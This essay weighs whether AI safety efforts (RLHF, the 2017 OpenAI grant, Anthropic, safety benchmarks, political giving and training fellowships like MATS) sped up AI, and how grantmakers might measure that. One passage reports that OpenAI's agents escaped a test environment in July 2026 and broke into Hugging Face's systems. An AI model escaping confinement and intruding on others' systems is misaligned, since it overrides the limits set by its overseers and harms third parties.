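Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the main reason ChatGPT succeeded where the earlier GPT-3 had not. Christiano thought that a free, convenient chat window and a better underlying model mattered more. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained on example answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so aggressively that he considered it commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. Neither comparison settles the question,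 because the Bing chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways, and ordinary tests reveal little about how a product handles hostile users.

They also disagreed about how much time was lost. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to yearly AI investment of $200 to $500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5%. If progress is proportional to spending, that is one to two and a half weeks of extra progress in a year. Christiano put the expected effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment and might start a race between Microsoft and Google. RLHF accounts for only part of these figures, which cover the whole product. Christiano made a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

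Let g be the amount by which a piece of research lowers the chance of catastrophe, T the number of weeks by which it brings dangerous AI forward, and c the increase in the chance of catastrophe for each week lost. If lost time is the only indirect effect, the flow-through ratio is

f = −cT/g.

The research does more harm than good when the risk added by lost weeks (cT) is larger than the risk the research removes (g). If each lost week added 0.01 percentage points to the risk (an invented figure), losing four weeks would add 0.04 points and losing 16 weeks would add 0.16.

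Christiano thinks c is small. He argues that developers who hold back now may catch up faster later, and that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He also expects safety research in general to cause little acceleration, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. That is a reasonable starting point for a typical project, but a single popular product could have a larger effect than hundreds of typical projects.

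The benefit, g, also depends on the counterfactual. Habryka complained that people defended RLHF research by claiming both that it would not have happened without them and that its harms would have happened anyway. The two claims are compatible if safety researchers developed the method years before it had commercial value, and companies would have developed it themselves once they needed it. In that case, the early work gave researchers a head start without leading to earlier products. But Christiano concedes that much of the planned follow-up work needed far larger models than he had expected, so researchers could have waited and lost little.

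RLHF was therefore beneficial if companies would soon have found it or an equally useful substitute anyway, and if the head start led to better safety methods. It was harmful if companies would otherwise have been unable to make progress for a year or more and safety researchers would have used that time well. The method's origins and its use in ChatGPT are documented, but every estimate of how many weeks were gained or lost is conjecture.

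### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that a funder with a board seat could respond to unforeseeable events. It did not mention the risk of speeding up AI development in its published reasons.

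Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, then worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to want an outside assessment of the grant, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

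Later arguments about the grant's effect depend on what OpenAI would have done without it. One participant in an online discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. An extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73% if OpenAI has $100 million from other sources, but only from 95% to 96% if it has $300 million. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, thought that without it OpenAI would have raised its next funding round sooner. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's conversion into a partly commercial company.

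The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Another defender guessed that people with safety or effective altruist motives brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. Most of them did not join because of the grant, but if it accounted for even 1% of their effect, it would have brought AI forward by 2 to 11 days.

The benefits of the board seat are hard to check. One person recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years, which some people saw as a benefit of the grant. But if the computing power used for training grows 4.2-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount is only about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for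 the work.

Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He guessed that the company cared more about the risks than whichever one would have taken its place.

The grant did good if the money replaced other funding and Karnofsky used his board seat to influence decisions that another director would not have influenced. It did harm if the money or the endorsement helped OpenAI get ahead faster and the board seat changed little. The public record documents the payment, the seat and the personal ties, but no specific decision that the seat changed, so the case for the grant depends mainly on trusting people who were involved.

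### The founding and growth of Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees and went public in November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

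Some of the founders had already done much to advance AI. Amodei's team at OpenAI built GPT-3, and the journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Colleagues suggested a more gradual approach, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model quickly to get ahead, then delay its release to allow time to make it safe. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 by June 2020, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into large language models.

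Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the company, argues that this work brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, because Google and Chinese companies held back until ChatGPT proved there was a market. The usual defence is that if developers wait, cheap chips accumulate and later progress is more sudden. Ellen replies that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so buying them earlier doesn't reduce the surplus. Christiano thinks the effect of waiting was real. He also thinks safety researchers' role in training language models is a stronger argument against their work than RLHF is.

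Safety-minded donors helped finance Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested in its first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried put in $500 million about a year later. Tallinn believes the founders could have raised as much from ordinary investors, perhaps on better terms. If so, the donors' money made little difference, but the community's approval may still have had a larger effect on where engineers chose to work.

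Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. A year later, a leaked investor presentation described plans for a model ten times as capable as any that existed, at a cost of $1 billion. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

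The most careful defence of Anthropic is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which Carlsmith wrote when he was about to join the company. He argues that leading AI companies can do things outsiders can't, such as trying out safety methods on the most advanced models and sharing credible evidence of danger. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, and he feels worse about the world when he imagines it without the company. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he worries that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent and that salaries and shares can distort people's views.

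Whether Anthropic reduced or increased the risk from AI depends on what its founders would have done instead. It probably reduced the risk if they would have stayed at OpenAI and built much the same models under leaders they distrusted. It probably increased the risk if they would have done safety research elsewhere or campaigned for limits, and other companies would have moved more slowly without a strong new rival. History gives some support to the second view, because concern that the leading company was careless has twice led people to start a competitor. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI.

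### Safety tests that measure general ability

Some safety research produces benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable. Across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used for training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

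If models' scores on a test of honesty have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, differences in ability account for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in scores, and everything else, including chance, accounts for the other 19%. A grantee who raises the score by making a model smarter has mostly done what companies would have done anyway.

Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work towards goals that researchers can empirically separate from general progress in AI ability. This definition is useful for deciding whether a project needs a grant, but not whether a quality matters. For example, a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients even though the improvement needed no safety funding. A low correlation with general ability also doesn't make a benchmark useful, since random scores would have a correlation of zero. And a benchmark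 that has correlated with ability so far could become valuable if that changes, for example if more capable models start to deceive people more often.

A safety benchmark is useful if it leads developers to fix a problem that a more capable model would still have. But it can do harm if regulators or customers accept a rising score as proof of safety and relax other precautions, or if it gives developers a better target for improving general ability. Correlations between safety benchmark scores and general ability are documented, but any estimate of how often they have misled people or sped up development is conjecture.

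### Laws, attention and competition

In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a promise not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Christiano supported such policies because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder. Habryka objected that the name implies companies can keep scaling up responsibly, which he doubted. The policies helped if governments later built on them and would otherwise have done nothing, but did harm if governments would otherwise have passed stricter laws.

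Anthropic also tries to influence legislation directly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discussed a leaked bill that the company had drafted. The bill was stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A federal law can therefore leave people less safe than none, depending on which state laws would have survived without it.

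Both sides of the debate over AI regulation now spend heavily on politics. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a personal gift from Amodei to a similar cause. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife fund Leading the Future, which supports candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises safety campaigners for raising money through non-profits that can keep their donors secret. The donations are documented, but nobody knows whether the industry would have spent as much if safety groups had stayed out of elections.

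Public attention can also help or harm. ChatGPT alerted the public to AI and alarmed Google's leaders, who merged their two research groups to compete. Christiano thinks that drawing such public attention a week earlier does little harm and may be good, because so few people were working on the risks beforehand. Habryka expected a race between two giant companies to make regulation much harder. Another participant in their discussion replied that giant companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Earlier attention is useful if governments and researchers respond to it faster than investors do.

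### Donations from AI wealth

The growth of AI companies has also created money for charity, including AI safety and global health. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were worth about $144 billion a few days after the company went public. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares. The company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling.

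The value of the founders' pledges changes with the price of the company.

| 2026 | Estimated value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|
| February, private valuation | $38 billion |
| October, private valuation | $80 billion |
| November, at the public offering price | $112 billion |

The February figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and the October figure comes from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

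Some donors invest in AI companies partly for this reason. Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If ordinary investors would have bought the same shares, his investment barely changes the company but directs some of its profits to charity. He also points out that his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs the most money. The argument is weaker if his investment reassures engineers who would otherwise have stayed away, or makes him less willing to criticise the company.

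Even very large donations could not make up for a modest increase in the risk of extinction. Spending $10 billion on programmes as cost-effective as bed nets in Uganda would avert about two million deaths. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths among people alive today. A donor who counts these gifts as a benefit of Anthropic's founding therefore still has to decide whether the company makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

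The gifts could also affect the organisations that are supposed to watch AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, to investigate. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, but TNW expects future funding for such work to depend increasingly on shares in AI companies. A crash in those shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies, perhaps just when the companies were under pressure to take more risks.

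Donors with shares in a company may also avoid funding its harshest critics. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's founders, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. However, the non-profit still has more to give away when the shares rise.

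Safety organisations have different rules about money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. Whether a donation has softened any organisation's conclusions is conjecture. A gift does good if it pays for scrutiny that nobody else would fund, but it does harm if it replaces independent money or makes the recipient unwilling to say that the donor's company should stop.

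## How can a grant to train AI safety researchers be evaluated?

Data can't settle most of the arguments about OpenAI's grant or human-feedback training, but training programmes at least keep records of who applied, who took part and where they work now. These records don't show how many alumni would have ended up in the same jobs anyway, and the value of a training grant depends heavily on that number. The sums are large. Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which makes grants to recruit, train and support people to work on a problem, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the team.

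### From applicants to risk

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works with an experienced mentor and receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, according to MATS. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. A grant to MATS reduces risk only if it changes what some of those 120 people do and their new work makes AI safer.

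| Link in the chain | What programmes can report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Numbers and scores | Whether rejected applicants found another way in |
| Places | Numbers and costs | The value of mentors' time |
| Additional people in the field | Alumni's opinions about what they would have done | A comparison with similar people who did not take part |
| Jobs | Employers, from surveys or LinkedIn | Who would have got the job instead |
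| Work | Papers and new organisations | Agreement on which work helps |
| Risk | Nothing | Any measurement |

The third link can change the cost of a result many times over. The stipend and computing cost $27,000 per fellow. If one fellow in four would not otherwise have entered the field, the cost is $108,000 per additional person. If the share is only one in 20, the cost is $540,000.

An additional person may also take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, in which case the field has not grown. Some programmes mainly speed up the progress of people who would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says it emphasises acceleration over conversion because producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship. If a fellow would have entered the field a year later without MATS, the programme has added a year of work to the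 field rather than a whole career.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

The first detailed attempt to model the whole chain up to research came from the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation that runs some of these programmes itself. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to fool with doctored inputs. The expected number per participant is

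researcher type × ability × the sum over 60 years of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI).

The model calculates this with and without the programme and takes the difference. In its simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then spend 58 years on relevant research instead of irrelevant research:

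10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

The full model counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. It treats research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. The centre also used the same unit to model events for working researchers.

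| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
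| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying one very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event cost about $15 a guest, and the model counts about half a year of extra research per guest. It apparently assumes that one event makes guests' later work about 25% more relevant to safety, which nobody measured. Most of the other inputs were also quick guesses, and the centre presents the results as a starting point for discussion. A programme's result could differ a thousandfold depending on which of two plausible views about relevant research is used.

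Timing matters almost as much. Undergraduate stipends score 18,000 per $1 million before adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and the falling value of later research, and 340 after them. The centre discounts research by 20% a year because early work can shape a small field, so a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models would rate student programmes much higher.

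The unit doesn't count work in policy, management or communications. The published examples also don't subtract anything for harm. They value research that does nothing for safety at zero, so a student who goes on to speed up the development of the most advanced AI systems counts the same as one who takes a job unrelated to AI.

### Where alumni work now

Programmes have published more about their alumni since 2023. A 2024 MATS survey found that 78% of respondents were doing research on AI alignment or control, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share doing safety research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. More recently, MATS has reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

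Other programmes give less detail. BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses, advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. If the 25% applied to all alumni, that would be more than 2,500 people. An October 2026 interview on its blog puts the number of people working full time on making AI go well at two to three thousand, so either the 25% covers only some of the alumni or many of the roles are outside the field. GovAI (2025), which trains policy researchers, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the destinations of its alumni that year. Such a list is weak evidence of a programme's success without the number of alumni who went elsewhere.

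Counts of everyone working in AI safety don't show how much training grants contributed to the field's growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 people. The field has clearly grown, but ChatGPT appeared in the same period and would have drawn people in without any training grants.

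The main evidence on what would have happened without a programme is its alumni's own opinions. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" can describe a wide range of probabilities. 30% would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many fellows were determined enough to find another route. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper research programme, estimated that it turns 5 to 10% of participants into AI safety researchers. The estimate would fall to 1.6% if the camp had this effect on none of the people who didn't answer the survey.

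No large programme appears to have published a comparison between the people it accepted and similar people it rejected. Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail, according to Kidd, but has not released the results.

### Several programmes, one person

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and they named up to four influences on their careers. University groups were the most common influence, named by 25% of respondents, followed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, named by 20%. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that its field-building team funded.

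80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this result in arguing that the field would have grown much less without such work. The survey only weakly supports this claim. Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the programmes, and they knew which funder was asking. The survey also left out people who took part in the same programmes but went into unrelated work. An influence can also be important without being necessary, since someone who joined a university group might have read the same books without it.

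The answers also show how easily several programmes can claim credit for the same person. In the published table, 329 people mentioned more than 400 influences in total. Kidd lists seven influences on his career, including a university group, a book, a workshop and two parts of MATS. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 139 had done at least one other fellowship. If every fellowship claimed full credit for each of its alumni, those 647 people would be counted at least 786 times.

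A funder that supports many programmes should count each person once for the whole set, then estimate how the total would change if it dropped one programme. Dividing the credit equally among the programmes doesn't show this. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS, and he also credits personal grants and the donors who provided the starting capital. If all three were necessary, a funder that paid for all of them and added up their separate effects would count Apollo three times. Adding up separate effects can also give too low a total. If either of two fellowships would have been enough to bring someone into the field, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the person would not have joined without at least one of them.

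### Mentors, other funders and new organisations

Mentors give up research time to train people. A MATS programme now pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, according to MATS. If each mentor spends one day a week on this for 12 weeks, that is 1,200 working days, or about five years of research. If an experienced researcher's year is worth five of a newcomer's, the lost research is worth 25 newcomer-years. Fellows' work on their mentors' projects makes up for some of this. The post from Coefficient Giving's team argues that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by starting or helping to lead field-building organisations. If they did, the research they would otherwise have done would also be lost.

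Funging lowers the value of training grants, as it does for nets. A commenter on the same post expects donors from Anthropic to bring much more money into AI safety soon. Trained people would then become more valuable, because money would no longer be the main constraint. But another donor would also be more likely to have paid to train them.

Some alumni found organisations or train others. If each entrant eventually brings in m more, and each of those does the same, one entrant becomes

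1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

people. With m at 0.2, that is 1.25. The multiplier increases harm as well as benefit, so it makes a good programme better and a bad one worse. It can change the sign only if recruits do a different mix of work from the people who recruited them.

### How much harm does a capability researcher do?

Estimates of how many alumni advance AI capability vary by source. The figure in the 2024 survey was 1.4%, but two more people later reported such jobs, bringing the total to three. MATS says one of these jobs was in pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. Clay estimates that about 4.5% of fellows work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A MATS team member has put the ratio of safety jobs to capability jobs among alumni at 8 to 1.

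The same person guesses that one new safety researcher offsets the harm from 10 to 100 new capability researchers. The usual argument is that fewer people work on safety. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capability. One more safety researcher then increases safety work by 0.1%, while one more capability researcher speeds up AI by at most 0.01%. That leaves at most 0.01% less time for safety work, so the harm is at most a tenth of the benefit.

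This holds for average researchers, but a few people matter far more than the average. If a capability researcher has a 99% chance of doing 0.1 units of harm and a 1% chance of doing 300 units, for instance by founding a leading AI company, the expected harm is about 3.1 units. Rare successes can raise the expected benefit of safety researchers in the same way.

### A worked estimate

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a grant brings ten additional people into AI. Seven do safety work worth +1 a year each, and three do capability work worth −h each. The yearly total is

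7 − 3h,

which turns negative when h is above about 2.3. The result also depends on what the ten people would have done without the grant.

| Counterfactual | Yearly total | Negative when h is above |
|---|---|---|
| None would have worked in AI | 7 − 3h | 2.3 |
| Three of the seven would have done safety work anyway | 4 − 3h | 1.3 |
| Two of the seven would have done capability work | 7 − h | 7 |

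Moving someone from AI capabilities work to safety work adds to safety research and also prevents the harm their capabilities work would have done. A programme that recruits engineers from AI companies could therefore do more good than one that recruits physicists, even if both have the same share of alumni in safety jobs.

The decay rate matters when people leave the two kinds of work at different speeds. The table uses the earlier decay formula, 1/(d + q), with a discount rate of 10%.

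| Share leaving each year | Total value | Negative when h is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% leave safety, 10% leave capability | 35 − 15h | 2.3 |
| 20% leave safety, 5% leave capability | 23 − 20h | 1.2 |
| 5% leave safety, 20% leave capability | 47 − 10h | 4.7 |
| 10% move from safety to capability, nobody leaves capability | 35 − 65h | 0.5 |

In the last row, the grant becomes harmful at a much lower h because every safety researcher who leaves becomes a capability researcher. A survey taken a year after the programme would miss most of these moves. If all alumni start in safety and 80% are still there after two years, about 11% leave each year. Nobody has published how many of those who leave join capability teams.

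The work may also lose value. One commenter on the post from Coefficient Giving's team expects that about half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Another participant said that many newcomers do useful work within a year, in answer to a separate question about whether advanced AI might arrive too soon for field-building to be worthwhile.

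### Where the comparison with health charities fails

Researchers have tested bednets in several trials and agree that fewer deaths are better. Funders of AI safety training have no comparable trials and no such agreement about what counts as a good result. They could test the early steps between training and reduced risk by assigning training places at random, but they couldn't run a trial of the effect on catastrophe. Kidd would like to see a "GiveWell for AI safety", but points out that the reduction in risk is unobservable in the near term and that proxies for it may be highly misleading.

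A funder also learns less from repeating a training programme than from repeating a bednet campaign, because conditions in AI change faster than mosquitoes do. The 2023 career survey, for example, mainly describes influences from 2020 to 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The results are also harder to value. A death averted has roughly the same value whoever averts it, but two experts can look at the same alumnus in the same job at an AI company and disagree about whether the programme did good or harm.

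### A procedure for grantmakers

A funder can still compare grants more carefully than by counting alumni in safety jobs.

1. **List effects in both directions before estimating any of them.** For a fellowship, the list includes researchers who start earlier and new organisations, but also capability hires, mentors' lost research and displaced funders. A participant in the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* advises people not to start a career in the field unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it. Funders could ask applicants the same question.
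2. **Give each effect a range.** Suppose that 5 to 25% of 120 fellows are additional, that 2 to 11% of those do capability work, that h is between 0.1 and 3, and that mentoring costs 5 to 25 research years. If each career is worth five years of work after decay and discounting, the total runs from about −8 to +142 research years. The low end is negative only because of mentors' time, so a funder should look into that first.
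3. **Do not shrink harms to zero.** As with GiveWell's adjustments, weak evidence is a reason to move an estimate towards a realistic prior. Every published count of alumni finds some in capability work, so zero is not realistic.
4. **Apply the same rules to rival grants.** If a fellowship loses credit for alumni who join AI companies, a research grant should lose credit for methods that help those companies build stronger models. Otherwise the programme that publishes the most about its alumni will look the worst.
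5. **Name the observation that would change the decision.** A funder could decide in advance to cut a fellowship's grant if accepted applicants are hardly more likely to work in AI safety 18 months later than the best applicants it rejected.

The comparison in the last step doesn't need a lottery, because programmes already score their applicants and most of the jobs are public. If each group had 100 people, and 80% of one group and 60% of the other had safety jobs, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 6 points. One round of applications could therefore be enough to detect a large effect, but several programmes would have to pool their data to detect a gap of 5 points. The comparison would provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may produce most of the value and may also be the most likely to succeed without help.
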